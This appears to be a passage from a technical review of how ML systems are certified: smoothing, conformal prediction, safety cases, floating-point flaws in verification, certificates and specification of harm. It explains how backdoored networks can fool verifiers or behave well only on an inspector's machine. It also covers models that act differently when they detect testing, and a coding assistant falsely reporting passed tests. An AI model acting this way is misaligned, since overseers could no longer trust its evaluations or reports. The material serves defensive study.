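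The proof asks how fast the vote can change. Moving the image by a distance d moves the whole cloud of noisy copies by d, and some copies may cross into a region where f gives a different label. Cohen and colleagues showed that the worst case is a flat boundary at right angles to the move. When p is 0.99, that boundary lies 2.33 standard deviations from the centre of the cloud. After the move, the winning label still has a share of at least

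Φ(Φ⁻¹(p) − d/σ)

With σ = 0.5, this is 91 per cent at d = 0.5 and falls to 50 per cent at d = 1.16, where the label could change. They also proved that knowing only the vote shares is not enough to guarantee any larger radius.

The argument holds for any f, so f can be a network of any size or design. In recent versions, f often includes a diffusion model, which is trained to remove noise and cleans each copy before classification, as *Dual Randomized Smoothing* (2025) describes. The theorem treats the diffusion model and the classifier together as f.

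Nobody can compute p exactly for a large network, so Cohen and colleagues estimated it by sampling. They used 100 noisy copies to guess the winning label and another 100,000 to find a lower limit on its probability, with at most a 0.1 per cent chance of error. The formula must use this lower limit as p, not the share observed in the vote. If the limit is one half or less, the program gives no certificate. A unanimous vote is equivalent to a test record with no failures, so the reasoning behind the rule of three applies. If all 100,000 votes agree, p is at least 1 − 6.9/100,000 at 99.9 per cent confidence. That gives a radius of about 3.8σ, the largest that any classifier can get from that many copies, however robust it is.

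The guarantee depends on knowing the noise. This is an unusually safe assumption because the program generates the noise itself, and an adversary who picks the image can't influence it. But if the program reuses the same random numbers and the adversary learns them, the adversary can search for an image on which that particular sample gives a misleading result. The guarantee also no longer holds if whoever deploys the system drops the vote to save time and runs f alone.

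Even with the noise intact, an adversary can often make the system abstain by choosing an image inside the certified radius that brings the vote close to a tie. A system in daily use takes far fewer noisy copies of an image than certification does, often too few to establish which label is ahead. On ordinary photographs, one of Cohen and colleagues' classifiers abstained 12 per cent of the time with 100 copies and 1 per cent of the time with 10,000.

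*LipNeXt* (2026) argues for networks with a strict limit on how fast their outputs can change, which give robustness guarantees without sampling. It objects that even an error rate below 0.1 per cent rules out smoothing for security-critical uses, and that reducing the rate takes many more noisy copies. The second point looks overstated, because with a unanimous vote, cutting the chance of error from one in a thousand to one in a billion only triples the number of copies needed for the same radius. Computing time is a better objection. A certificate takes thousands to tens of thousands of runs of the network per image, and in 2019 Cohen and colleagues needed 110 seconds for each full-sized photograph.

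### Conformal prediction

A smoothed classifier can give a stable answer that is wrong. Conformal prediction addresses correctness by replacing a model's single answer with a set of answers that contains the true one with a chosen probability. The National Academies' *Machine Learning for Safety-Critical Applications* (2025) illustrates this with three photographs of fox squirrels, each given a set of possible labels built to include the right one 99 per cent of the time.

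Suppose the target is 90 per cent and there are 99 *calibration examples*, which are labelled examples that played no part in training. For each one, compute a score for how badly the model's output fits the true label, such as 1 minus the probability the model gave that label. Sort the 99 scores and take the 90th smallest as a threshold. For a new photograph, the set consists of every label that scores at or below the threshold. Then

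P(true label is in the set) ≥ 0.90

This follows from ranking the score of the new photograph's true label together with the other 99 scores, from lowest to highest. If the 100 examples are *exchangeable*, meaning that every ordering of them is equally likely, the new score is equally likely to have any rank from 1 to 100. Leaving ties aside, the true label is in the set exactly when that rank is 90 or lower, which happens with probability 90/100. In general, with n calibration examples and a target of 1 − α, the threshold is the kth smallest score, where k is (n + 1)(1 − α) rounded up.

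The guarantee holds even if the model is poor, but a poor model produces large sets. A set containing every label is useless, even though it always includes the right one.

The 90 per cent is an average over both possible calibration sets and inputs. With any particular calibration set of 99 examples, the true coverage typically differs from 90 per cent by about 3 percentage points. Coverage can also vary between kinds of input. If four fifths of the photographs are from daytime and their prediction sets always contain the true label, the prediction sets for night-time photographs could omit the true label half the time and the overall coverage would still be 90 per cent.

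Exchangeability fails when the population shifts, for example when engineers calibrate on summer photographs and deploy the system in winter. It also fails when an adversary picks the inputs. The prediction set misses the true label for one photograph in ten, and the adversary can send only those photographs. The National Academies say that calibration has to fit conditions after deployment, and point out that a car can keep recalibrating because it learns within a few seconds where other cars and pedestrians went. A system that predicts whether a tumour will return might wait years to learn the outcome.

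### Generalisation bounds

A generalisation bound says how much worse a model can do on new inputs than it did on its training data. In the simplest version, training chooses one function from a finite collection H, using n independent examples. With probability at least 1 − δ over the draw of those examples, every function in H satisfies

true error ≤ training error + √((ln|H| + ln(1/δ)) / 2n)

where |H| is the number of functions in the collection. It has to appear because training picks whichever function does best on the sample, and the more functions there are, the better the luckiest one will look.

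With only one function in H, 10,000 examples and δ = 0.05, the added term is 1.2 percentage points. This is the ordinary case of testing a finished model on fresh data. For a network with a million 32-bit weights, H contains 2^32,000,000 functions, and the same 10,000 examples give an added term of about 3,300 percentage points, which is useless because an error rate can't exceed 100 per cent. Reducing the term to 10 points would take over a billion examples. Researchers have tighter bounds for trained networks that compress well or end up close to where training started, but a fresh test set usually gives a better figure.

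The formula is still useful for showing how comparing many models on one test set widens the margin of error. If a team tries 1,000 models on the same 10,000 test examples and reports the best, H contains 1,000 functions and the margin nearly doubles to 2.2 percentage points.

The bound assumes that the training examples and later inputs are drawn independently from the same distribution. The National Academies say that theory based on this assumption no longer holds when the distribution changes, "as it inevitably does in real applications".

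A system that can detect when it is being tested breaks the assumption that tests represent real use. Volkswagen sold diesel cars with software that recognised an official emissions test and fully controlled pollution only during the test. A learned model might also behave differently under test, without anyone having planned it, if some feature distinguishes the test prompts from real ones. Running more tests of the same kind will not reveal the difference.

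### Can tests alone be enough?

The argument that testing alone cannot certify a high-stakes system has five premises:

1. Some systems must fail extremely rarely, because one failure can kill many people.
2. Showing by testing that the failure rate is below r takes about 3/r failure-free trials.
3. For the rates in question, nobody can run that many trials before release.
4. Methods that promise the same result from fewer trials rest on assumptions that a feasible amount of testing cannot confirm.
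5. Even a long enough test covers only inputs that arise in the same way as the test inputs.

The arithmetic is sound, but people can reasonably dispute how rare failures must be and how many trials are feasible. Waymo (2026) reports driving more than 4 million miles a week, so its fleet covers Kalra and Paddock's 275 million miles in about 16 months, not 12.5 years. But it drives those miles after release, on public roads with paying passengers. Developers can run more trials in simulation before release, but they must then assume that the simulator resembles the road. The argument is therefore strongest for systems with failures that would be unacceptable even once, which is why Dalrymple and colleagues apply it to advanced AI. For everyday failures of a language model, researchers can do a great deal with samples, including producing certificates for stated distributions of prompts.

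Scrivens (2026), in *Information-Theoretic Limits of Safety Verification for Self-Improving Systems*, proves a formal version of part of the argument. The paper considers an AI system that repeatedly proposes changes to its own weights, with a gate that accepts or rejects each change. One kind of gate is a classifier that uses a few measured features to judge whether a change looks safe. If safe and unsafe changes overlap in those features, the classifier can rule out accepting an unsafe change only by rejecting every change. In Scrivens's example, the system proposes a million changes, and the chances of wrongly accepting an unsafe one may add up to no more than 1 over all of them. The best possible classifier would then accept about 87 good changes. A sound verifier would accept about 500,000, assuming it can find a proof for half of the good ones.

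Scrivens's own experiment shows that this comparison makes proof look better than it is. The experiment used GPT-2, a 2019 language model with 124 million weights, and allowed changes to 147,456 added numbers. The verifier accepted 35 per cent of the safe changes and no unsafe ones, but this result holds only if Scrivens correctly estimated certain constants that limit how fast the system's behaviour can change. Without estimates, the result held only for systems with up to 17,408 adjustable numbers.

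Most proofs about physical systems depend on a similar condition. The quadrotor proofs, for instance, need measurements to confirm that the network accurately imitates the craft's motion. If engineers are 99.9 per cent sure that their model of an aircraft is right, even a perfect proof about the model doesn't justify claiming a failure rate of one in a billion flights. Butler and Finelli conceded that no experiment could show whether formal verification beats voting programs at such low failure rates, so the choice has to rest on extrapolation or on reasoning without experiments.

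Testing also finds failures that nobody specified. A passenger can notice that the car brakes for a picture of a stop sign on a billboard, which a verifier would miss unless somebody had written down a property that covers it. Road tests can also include rain, which proofs about small pixel changes leave out. They also work with the best perception models, which the National Academies describe as orders of magnitude ahead of what verification methods can handle.

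Proof works better than testing when someone can describe the possible inputs mathematically, especially when an adversary will choose among them. But only observation can show whether that description matches the inputs the system receives in practice.

### Safety cases

Engineers combine proofs and test results in a *safety case*, a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is safe enough for a stated use. The argument breaks one overall claim into smaller claims until each is narrow enough for a proof, a test result or other evidence to support.

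The claim that a car with automatic emergency braking will not hit a pedestrian in its lane at up to 30 miles an hour on a dry road can be divided into three smaller claims. The first is that the car stops in time whenever the camera system reports the pedestrian from at least 40 metres away. Reachability analysis might prove this for every speed in the range, given measurements of the brakes and tyres. The second is that the camera system does report pedestrians from that distance. No one can define a pedestrian mathematically, so this claim has to be tested on samples, and 30,000 independent encounters without a miss would support a miss rate of at most one in 10,000. The third is that the car recognises a wet road and slows down, which requires a monitor and tests of the monitor.

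Laying the argument out this way shows that more work on the braking proof would not strengthen the overall guarantee. Because of the proof, engineers don't have to test every combination of speed and distance, but the evidence as a whole still can't support a claim stronger than one miss in 10,000 encounters.

A change of design could provide a stronger guarantee. Suppose the engineers add a short program that brakes whenever the radar shows a large object within stopping distance, and the program is simple enough to verify completely. After the proof, they might judge that the program has a one in 1,000 chance of containing any flaw. Hardware faults aside, the car then fails to brake only if the camera system misses the pedestrian and the short program is flawed, which has a probability of at most one in 10 million.

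This multiplication is easier to defend than the one Butler and Finelli criticized. The short program either has a flaw or does not, regardless of what the camera sees, so the engineers have to show that their doubts about the two programs are unrelated, but not that the programs fail on different inputs. If the same person wrote both sets of requirements and forgot about children on scooters, the doubts are related and the figure is invalid.

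At NASA, Johnson and Butler argued in *Design for Validation* that formal verification of life-critical systems is tractable only if designers build the systems with verification in mind.

Waymo uses a safety case before release and road data afterwards. It assesses each new version of its software against acceptance criteria for the vehicle, its driving and how the company operates it. In one study, it reconstructed fatal crashes from Chandler, Arizona, in simulation. Its software avoided all of them when it replaced the driver who had started the crash, and 82 per cent when it replaced the other driver. Waymo cannot use the crash record from public roads to certify the next version, which is a different system, but it uses the record to check whether its approval process gave the right result for earlier versions.

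## The difference between the verified model and the running system

A proof in a safety case is about a mathematical object, such as a function with fixed weights. A car runs a program on a chip instead, using numbers from a camera. Five things can come between the proof and the car:

1. The proof usually uses exact numbers, while the chip rounds.
2. The order in which the chip adds numbers can change the result.
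3. Sensors and pre-processing, such as resizing an image, determine what the network receives.
4. Engineers may retrain or compress the network after the proof.
5. The verifier may have a fault, in which case there may be no valid proof at all.

### Rounding and the order of addition

Most machine-learning software uses 32-bit floating-point numbers, which keep 24 significant binary digits. This format can store every whole number up to 2²⁴, or 16,777,216, but only every second one just above that. A chip that adds 1 to 16,777,216 therefore has to round the answer, and the standard rule takes it back to 16,777,216. As a result,

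(16,777,216 + 1) − 16,777,216 = 0

(16,777,216 − 16,777,216) + 1 = 1

In exact arithmetic both expressions equal 1, so they are interchangeable in a proof that uses exact numbers. A unit in a network may add up thousands of terms, and different chips and software libraries add them in different orders. Manino, Farias and colleagues (2025) point out in *Floating-Point Neural Network Verification at the Software Level* that ONNX, the file format VNN-COMP uses for networks, does not fix the order. Two machines can run the same file and get different outputs.

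Rounding can break a property of a single unit. In exact arithmetic, the function x/(1 + |x|), which some networks use in place of a ReLU, never falls as x rises. But when Manino and colleagues computed it in 32-bit arithmetic and raised x from 15 to about 15.000003, the output fell from 0.9375 to about 0.9374999. An error that small matters only if two scores are almost equal or if later layers magnify it. Researchers have found or built examples of both.

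### False guarantees

Jia and Rinard (2020), in *Exploiting Verified Neural Networks via Floating Point Numerical Error*, tested whether running networks could violate their robustness proofs. They trained two small image classifiers to be robust, one for handwritten digits and one for colour photographs, and checked them with a complete verifier called MIPVerify. For each classifier, they took 32 images that had been proved robust and adjusted the brightness of each until the proof only just succeeded. They then searched the supposedly safe region around each image for one that the running network would label differently. Repeating the search for five standard ways of computing the network's layers on ordinary and graphics processors gave 320 cases. In 82 of them they found such an image, so the guarantee was false for the running network. One fast method with larger rounding errors accounted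 for 32 of the 82.

CROWN, an incomplete verifier, avoided the same mistake on the adjusted digit images because its bounds were too loose to prove robustness for any of them. But when Jia and Rinard designed the network themselves, CROWN wrongly declared it robust under all five methods.

In *Fooling a Complete Neural Network Verifier* (2021), Zombori, Bánhelyi and colleagues showed that a verifier can give badly wrong results when an adversary supplies the network. They added a backdoor to a published digit classifier, so that slightly brightening one corner pixel made it give the wrong digit. Whether the verifier, MIPVerify, could detect the backdoor depended on a rounding error in its calculations. It reported that changes within the permitted limit could make the network mislabel 4.38 per cent of test images, the same figure as for the original network. The true figure was 100 per cent,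 because brightening the pixel was within that limit for every image.

Zombori and colleagues also proposed a defence, adding tiny random changes to the weights before verification. This disabled the backdoor about half the time. When the backdoor survived the smallest changes they tried, the verifier detected it on 98.3 per cent of test images. They expected other numerical attacks to get round this defence.

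*No Soundness in the Real World*, by Szász and colleagues, describes networks with planted backdoors that respond to the computing environment, such as the order of addition or the number of bits, rather than to a trigger in the image, as Murray (2026) recounts in *Lipschitz-Based Robustness Certification Under Floating-Point Execution*. Such a network can behave well on the inspector's machine and badly on the customer's, with the same weights and the same input.

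Murray's own experiments help to show how much this matters for ordinary networks. They tested a certifier that Murray and two colleagues had earlier built and proved correct, and which computes in exact fractions. It measures the winning label's lead over each rival and certifies an image if

lead > L · ε

where L limits how fast the lead can change as the image changes. L is usually an overestimate, and Murray wanted to know whether this leaves enough room to absorb the rounding in the running network. It does not. Murray found false certificates for all three networks tested, but only for distances between about 4 × 10⁻⁸ and 2 × 10⁻⁶, far too small to matter in practice. A search at the normal distances, using ordinary test images, found none.

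Murray then altered the weights to make the rounding errors about a million times larger. Accuracy fell by less than two percentage points, and the certifier still issued certificates for 9,549 of 10,000 digit images. At least 24 of those certificates were false, as were at least 370 (7.9 per cent) of those issued for the colour-photograph network.

Rounding is a minor threat at useful distances if a network's developers trained it in good faith, but a proof in exact arithmetic is much weaker evidence about a network from a supplier with a reason to cheat.

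### Proofs about rounded arithmetic

The direct repair is to prove the property for the arithmetic that the chip performs. A larger L would not be enough, because L · ε shrinks towards zero with ε, while the rounding error does not. Murray therefore adds a separate term:

lead > L · ε + E

Here E bounds the effect of rounding on the lead, both at the image and everywhere else in the region. The new check rejected every false certificate Murray had found.

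The new check also rejects some images that the old check correctly approved. The share of digit images with a certificate fell only from 95.7 to 95.5 per cent, but for colour photographs it fell from 46.1 to 18.9 per cent. Measuring the actual rounding errors before release raised the share for colour photographs to 33.0 per cent. With 64-bit numbers, the extra term did not reduce the share of images certified, but with 16-bit numbers the check could not certify a single image. This is a serious limitation because specialised AI chips often use 16 or even 8 bits.

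Most leading verifiers have no term for rounding error. Murray lists seven that assume exact arithmetic throughout, including α,β-CROWN and Marabou. The developers of PyRAT, another contest entrant, say in *The 6th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2025)* that their tool accounts for rounding.

Another approach is to translate the network into ordinary program code and check it with a general-purpose software verifier, which can analyse the code down to individual bits. Manino and colleagues tried eight such tools on 912 small programs with known answers. On average, the tools got 11 per cent right and 3 per cent wrong, and on the rest they ran out of time or memory or gave no verdict. The most productive tool, CBMC, gave 371 right answers and 121 wrong ones. Its wrong answers were all false alarms, which waste an engineer's time but do not create a false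 guarantee. PeSCo made the more dangerous mistake and reported 10 faulty programs as safe. None of the tools could handle networks much larger than a few hundred units.

Jia and Rinard suggest avoiding the problem by designing networks that use only coarse steps, so that the program can round away any error. For instance, adding whole numbers gives the same sum in any order as long as the total fits in the available bits. However, verifying networks with only a few bits per number can be even harder in the worst case.

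### Sensors, pre-processing and later changes

Suppose a program sharpens each camera image before passing it to a network, by doubling every pixel and subtracting the average of its neighbours. If each camera pixel can shift by up to ε, a sharpened pixel can shift by up to 2ε + ε = 3ε. A robustness proof for a distance of ε at the network's input therefore covers camera changes of only up to ε/3. Sharpening uses only multiplication and addition, so engineers can treat it as an extra first layer and verify it together with the network. But a proof about the network does not rule out mistakes in the deployed program, such as swapping the red and blue channels.

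Sensor errors also change what has to be proved. If a radar is accurate to within 50 feet, a rule for aircraft more than 1,500 feet away must hold for every reading above 1,450 feet.

Changing a network's weights after verification can invalidate the proof. For example, the toy network f(x) = 2 · max(0, x) − 3 · max(0, x − 1) has an output of at most 2 for every x from 0 to 2. If further training changes the first weight from 2 to 2.01, the output at x = 1 becomes 2.01, which violates the bound. Compression can also invalidate a proof, because storing weights in fewer bits changes most of them slightly.

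It is safest to verify the network again after every change, but a full set of proofs can take days, as it did when Reluplex was used on the aircraft networks. *Differential verification* can save some of this work by bounding how much the new network's outputs can differ from the old one's across a region. If "stop" led every other label by at least 0.5, and no score has moved by more than 0.1, the lead is still at least 0.3. Murray notes that these methods also assume exact arithmetic in both networks. They help less after heavy retraining, when the scores may have moved by more than the old lead.

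### Faults in the verifier

Verifiers are large programs written for speed, and they have bugs like other software. *The 5th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2024)* (Brix, Bak and colleagues, 2024) describes a bug in Marabou, which came third that year. The rival α,β-CROWN team found that Marabou gave unsound results on problems involving vision transformers. Marabou passed these problems to the commercial optimiser Gurobi, which sometimes reported that no counterexample existed when there should have been one.

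ESBMC, a software verifier that Manino and colleagues help to develop, had a worse fault. Its 2022 and 2023 versions declared many more programs safe than earlier ones had, and many of these verdicts were wrong. Nobody noticed the cause, a mistake in one of its proof methods, until the team released its first set of neural-network programs with known answers. On the current set, the number of wrong verdicts fell from 295 before the repairs to ten in the 2025 version and zero in the 2026 version.

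Conflicting answers from different verifiers can expose a fault, but agreement is limited evidence that the answers are correct, because several verifiers rely on Gurobi and may share its errors. Zombori and colleagues made MIPVerify give wrong answers with each of three optimisers, including Gurobi.

### Certificates and their checkers

Proving a whole verifier correct would be close to infeasible, according to *Proof-Carrying Neuro-Symbolic Code* (2025). A certificate makes this unnecessary, because only the small program that checks the certificate has to be correct.

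The network y = max(0, x1 + x2) + max(0, x1 − x2), with both inputs between −1 and 1, shows how this works. The property to prove was y ≤ 2.5. When both ReLUs are on, y = 2x1, so a counterexample would have to satisfy

x1 ≤ 1 and 2.5 < 2x1

Adding twice the first inequality to the second gives 2.5 < 2, which is impossible. The certificate for this case is the pair of multipliers, 2 and 1. *Proof-Carrying Verification for ReLU Networks via Rational Certificates* (2025) proposes storing such multipliers as exact fractions. The verifier can then find them by any method, even an unreliable one, because the checker only has to multiply and add. *Incremental Certificate Learning for Hybrid Neural Network Verification* (2025) shows that the time for each check grows in proportion to the size of the inequalities and the fractions.

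A full proof needs multipliers for every case the verifier split off, which is one reason certificates are so large. *Proof Minimization in Neural Network Verification* makes certificates smaller by deleting intermediate results that the final proof doesn't use. Some fast verifiers cannot yet produce certificates. According to *Abstraction-Based Proof Production in Formal Verification of Neural Networks* (2025), existing proof-producing tools do not support methods that replace the network with a simpler approximation. The paper proposes a proof in two parts. The first shows that the property holds for the approximation, and the second shows that the approximation covers everything the original network can do.

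The checker also needs scrutiny. Cordeiro and colleagues note that Marabou's built-in checker uses floating-point arithmetic. Other researchers have since built the first checker for neural networks that has been proved correct. In Murray's work, software called Rocq checked the mathematical argument, which Murray developed with AI assistance, but the certifier itself is about 2,000 lines of unverified Python.

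Certificates guard against faults in the verifier, but not against rounding in the network. A certificate in exact fractions applies only to a network that computes in exact fractions. The certifier that Murray tested was itself formally verified, but it issued false certificates because the real network, which rounds, differed from that ideal one.

### Run-time monitors

Some assumptions can only be checked while the system is running. A *run-time monitor* is a program that checks them and switches to a simpler fallback when one fails. For an aircraft network with five inputs, the monitor needs only ten comparisons to check that every input lies in the range the proof covers. It can also compare the aircraft's measured position with the position predicted by the equations of motion.

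Images are harder to monitor, because a new camera image will almost never fall inside a region that a local robustness proof covers. The monitor could instead compute a certificate for each image. Murray's basic check takes 2 to 8 milliseconds on a laptop for fairly small networks, and a camera that takes 30 images a second allows about 33 milliseconds for each.

A monitor has to warn that a proof's assumption has failed early enough for the system to respond. Suppose a braking proof assumes that a car can slow by 7 metres per second every second. From 30 miles an hour, the car would then stop in about 13 metres. If a wet road reduces the figure to 4, it needs about 22 metres. Detecting the poor grip during an emergency stop is too late, so the monitor has to estimate grip in advance, perhaps from gentler braking, and engineers have to test that estimate.

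A monitor that makes ten checks a second, with one false alarm per million checks, interrupts the car about once every 28 hours of driving. If the fallback is to stop in traffic, each interruption creates a new risk. The fallback therefore needs its own proof or tests. A monitor also cannot check an assumption that nobody wrote down or that no sensor can measure.

### What "verified" should disclose

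Jia and Rinard recommend that developers of sound verifiers state which implementations their results cover. For an image classifier, a full disclosure might read:

> The network in file F, run in 32-bit arithmetic by version 4.2 of library L on chip Q, gives each of 500 listed images the same label as every input within distance 0.3 of it. Distances are measured after resizing and sharpening. The proof allows for rounding and for any order of addition. Verifier W produced a certificate, and checker K, whose developers have proved it correct, accepted it. A monitor confirms at start-up that the file, library and chip are the ones named here. Any change to them requires a new proof.

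Few developers could truthfully write all of this today. A team whose verifier assumes exact numbers can still say "verified in exact arithmetic, with rounding not covered", and a team without a certificate can name the verifier and its version. If someone later finds a fault in that version, users will know which guarantees to recheck.

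## Choosing the property to prove

A disclosure like that lets a reader check almost everything about a guarantee except whether the property was worth proving. The *specification problem* is that an engineer can write down the wrong property, and then even a flawless proof establishes something nobody needed.

### Weak, empty and mistaken properties

A property is too weak if a system can satisfy it and still behave badly. Local robustness, for example, is too weak for a stop-sign classifier that has to work in rain. *Verified but Vacuous* (Vempaty, Sompalle and colleagues, 2026) gives the simpler case of a program that should return the largest number in a list. Its specification requires only that the answer be at least zero, so a program that always returns 0 passes verification, even though the largest number in [5, 3, 7] is 7.

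An *empty* property rules out nothing that could happen. A statement of the form "for every x: P(x) ⇒ Q(f(x))" is true if P never holds. Suppose a rule requires a car to brake if its speed is above 60 and an obstacle is within 40 metres. The engineer meant kilometres an hour, but the program measures speed in metres per second, and the model of the car allows no speed above 50. No reachable state meets the condition, so a verifier would prove the rule even if the car could not brake.

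A property is also empty if every possible output satisfies Q. *VerusEval* (Wang, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) checks for both faults by having the verifier try to prove that P is always false or that Q is always true. This test would catch the mistake about speed only if it included the limit of 50, because 70 is a valid number by itself.

A *mistaken* property is precise and constrains the system, but it is not what people meant. *Intent Formalization* (Lahiri, 2026) gives the example of a request to remove duplicates from the list [1, 2, 3, 2, 4]. One reading keeps a single copy of each number and gives [1, 2, 3, 4]. Another drops every number that occurs more than once and gives [1, 3, 4]. Both readings have exact specifications, and a verifier can prove a program correct against either. One of the ACAS Xu properties was also mistaken, and people noticed only because almost all the networks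 violated it.

A specification can allow wrong outputs and also exclude valid inputs. *Spec-Harness* (Misu, Lopes and colleagues, 2026) describes a method that swaps the case of a letter and returns any other character unchanged. An AI model wrote a specification for it that lets a lowercase letter become any capital letter, so a program that turned every "b" into "Q" would pass. It also excludes valid inputs such as "+". The verifier accepted this specification. Repairing it means tightening the condition on outputs and loosening the one on inputs.

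The technical names for these directions can mislead because writers use them differently. Lahiri calls a specification sound if it never rejects correct behaviour, whereas *Validating Autoformalized Specifications via Contrapuntal Languages* (2026) calls it sound if it never allows behaviour the user did not intend.

### From "never collide" to "be honest"

Some everyday safety words are easy to make exact. If d(t) is the gap between a car and the nearest object at time t, "never collide" becomes

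d(t) > 0 for every t from 0 to T

Dalrymple and colleagues count collision avoidance among the specifications that engineers already write routinely. However, a parked car violates a rule against collisions when another driver runs into it, so engineers usually prove something about the car's own conduct, such as that it always leaves enough room to stop. Someone also has to decide what counts as an object. If a drifting plastic bag counts, the car may brake hard in fast traffic.

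"Do not leak this key" is harder than it looks. A rule that the key must never appear in the output is too weak, because a program could print the key backwards, or reveal one digit at a time. A much stronger rule is that changing the key never changes the output:

for every input x and all keys k and k′: f(x, k) = f(x, k′)

This rule compares two runs of the program, so it is not a property in Alpern and Schneider's sense, where each execution passes or fails by itself. Formal-methods researchers call it a *hyperproperty*, and Dalrymple and colleagues allow such statements in safety specifications. The rule is too strong for many programs. For example, a program that signs messages has to produce signatures that depend on the key. Cryptographers then prove the weaker statement that nobody with realistic computing power could work out the key from the signatures if a certain mathematical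 problem is hard. That statement covers only the outputs it lists, so if it leaves out how long the program takes to answer, an attacker may be able to learn the key from the timing.

"Be honest" could mean that a system states only truths, which would require a specification of what is true, or that it never asserts what it believes to be false. Dalrymple and colleagues point out that verifying the second rule requires a reliable way to extract the system's beliefs, which is difficult for a network that nobody can interpret. Narrower rules are possible, such as requiring that a coding assistant never report a test as passed unless the log records a pass. That rule is exact and useful, but it doesn't prohibit lies about anything else.

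Such substitutes also risk running into Goodhart's law, which Dalrymple and colleagues cite. It is the observation that a measure stops being a good one once it becomes a target. For example, the number of complaints may track harm reasonably well until a system that must keep the number low does so by making it harder to complain.

### What a definition of harm needs

"Do not cause harm" requires a definition of causation and a baseline, meaning a level of well-being against which to judge the outcome.

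Richens, Beard and Thompson (2022), in *Counterfactual harm*, show why outcome statistics are not enough to measure harm. Suppose a disease kills half of untreated patients. One treatment cures 60 per cent and has no effect on the rest, half of whom recover anyway, so 80 per cent survive and nobody is harmed. A second treatment cures 80 per cent and kills 20 per cent. The survival rate is the same, but some of the patients it kills would have lived without it. If it kills without regard to who would have recovered, that is half of them, or 10 per cent of all patients. The survival rates alone would allow any figure from 0 to 20 per cent, so calculating the harm requires a causal model of how the treatment works.

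Richens and colleagues define harm as the expected value of

max(0, U(default) − U(actual))

Here U measures how well off the person is, and "default" is what would have happened under a chosen default action, such as giving a placebo. An AI system could then maximise U minus λ times the harm. A larger λ makes the system less likely to harm one person to benefit another.

Beckers, Chockler and Halpern (2022), in *A Causal Analysis of Harm*, disagree about both parts. On causation, they use an example in which Batman dies of a heart attack a millisecond before a cannonball hits him. He would have died anyway without the heart attack, so under a simple comparison of outcomes, the heart attack did him no harm. Their definition tests whether he would have lived without the heart attack while holding some facts fixed, in this case that the cannonball did not kill him. Richens and colleagues have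 a more general version that also handles such cases by tracing particular causal paths. Beckers and colleagues object that this version lets the modeller choose the paths and so tailor the verdict.

Their objection to the default action concerns a doctor who follows clinical guidelines and prescribes a drug that sets off a rare and terrible allergic reaction. If following the guidelines is the default action, the actual and default outcomes are the same and the harm is zero. Beckers and colleagues therefore use a default level of well-being. An event harms a person if

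1. the outcome leaves the person below the default level, and
2. the event, rather than some alternative, caused this outcome rather than a better one.

The default level depends on what people are entitled to expect, so the same causes and effects can amount to harm in one place but not in another. A diner who leaves no tip harms the waiter in the United States, where waiters rely on tips, but not in a country where nobody expects one.

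Beckers and colleagues apply the definition to a self-driving car that will hit a stationary vehicle in 8 seconds. The system allows a driver 10 seconds to react, so instead of alerting Bob, the driver, it steers into a fence, and he is slightly hurt. His outcome scores 0.5, where no injury scores 1 and the crash scores 0. With a default of 1, the car harmed him. It did not *strictly* harm him if its only other option was to do nothing, because that would have been worse. Bob replies that he could have steered clear if the car had alerted him. Adding that option to the model changes the verdict to strict harm. The two sides disagree about whether the model should include it, and the definition does not settle this. A companion paper, *Quantifying Harm* (2022), measures harm by how far the outcome falls below the lower of the default and the better alternative, which gives 0.5 for Bob.

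Other proposals use other baselines, and each has awkward cases. *Owner-Harm* (2026) compares an owner's position before and after their AI agent acts. By that measure, an agent that sells a collapsing investment harms its owner, even if waiting would have lost more money. In *Safeguarded AI* (2026), the plan for a research programme at Britain's Advanced Research and Invention Agency (ARIA), Ammann suggests bounding the probability of a harmful outcome relative to what would happen if the system did nothing. By that standard, a medical alarm that fails to sound when a patient's heart stops does no harm.

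*Understanding as an Explicit and Assessable Component of Frontier AI Safety Decisions* (2026) avoids the philosophical questions by setting thresholds. Its sample safety case for a coding agent defines unacceptable harm as a loss of more than $10 million, any death or more than one casualty over the lifetime of the products built with the agent. These harms can be counted, though somebody must still decide which losses the products caused.

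*SEAM* (2026), a benchmark for agents that operate computers, counts an action as harmful if a careful human reader would judge it harmful to the person it is for. No single screen in its tasks is harmful. The danger appears only when the agent combines facts from several screens, so a rule that checked one screen at a time would miss every case. Human judgement works well for scoring a benchmark, but a verifier can't use it without a mathematical model of the careful reader.

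Choosing the property also involves choosing a causal model. *The Limits of Predicting Agents from Behaviour* (2025) defines harm relative to an AI agent's internal model of the world. Under this definition, an agent whose model is badly wrong could do a great deal of harm while expecting to do none.

Harm can therefore be defined exactly, but in several incompatible ways, and proving that a system avoids harm under one definition does not prove it under another. Choosing the baseline also means deciding what risks people should have to accept, and engineers should not make that decision alone.

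### Software that nobody has specified

Mike Dodds, of the formal-methods company Galois, argues in *Specifications Don't Exist* (2025) that most software has no specification to verify it against, and that lack of time to write one is not the only reason. A compiler's natural specification is that the translated program should do what the original does, but nobody can state in comparable terms what a web browser must do. In Dodds's view, verifying a system that has a good specification is "merely expensive", and researchers have succeeded with compilers, cryptographic libraries and small operating-system kernels because these are unusually easy to specify.

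His main evidence is Galois's attempt, over several years, to formalise the PDF document format. PDF has a well-maintained official standard, but users blame the reader program when a document won't open. Each program therefore repairs faulty documents in its own way, and two programs can interpret the same file differently. Galois could not classify most of the files in a large collection as either good or bad. Its finished specification did not match real PDF readers or settle how they ought to behave.

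Dodds reports similar trouble with clients. When asked for a specification, they might produce two slides or 7,000 pages of prose. When Galois found that a system didn't match it, they often replied that the difference didn't matter, or that they had changed that part six months earlier.

The PDF case supports a slightly narrower conclusion than the title states. A standards body could declare one interpretation correct and write it down formally, but many documents that people rely on would then stop opening. People don't agree on the correct interpretation, and mathematics can't make them agree. In this respect, a general-purpose chatbot is much more like a browser than a compiler. If AI makes proofs easy to produce, Dodds expects engineers to verify every compiler and kernel and then get stuck, because even Claude can't tell them what to want.

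A specification can be useful without being complete, as Dodds accepts. The programming language Rust guarantees that a program written in its safe subset has no memory errors, a common source of security holes, whatever the program is for. Ammann points to HACMS, a project of the American defence research agency DARPA. Its verified components, including the seL4 kernel, withstood sustained attacks by hired testers on real systems, one of them a crewed helicopter. Verifying those components did not require specifying everything a helicopter should do. Dalrymple and colleagues propose similarly narrow targets, such as a machine that nobody can log in to without the right credentials, or a DNA synthesiser that cannot make certain pathogens.

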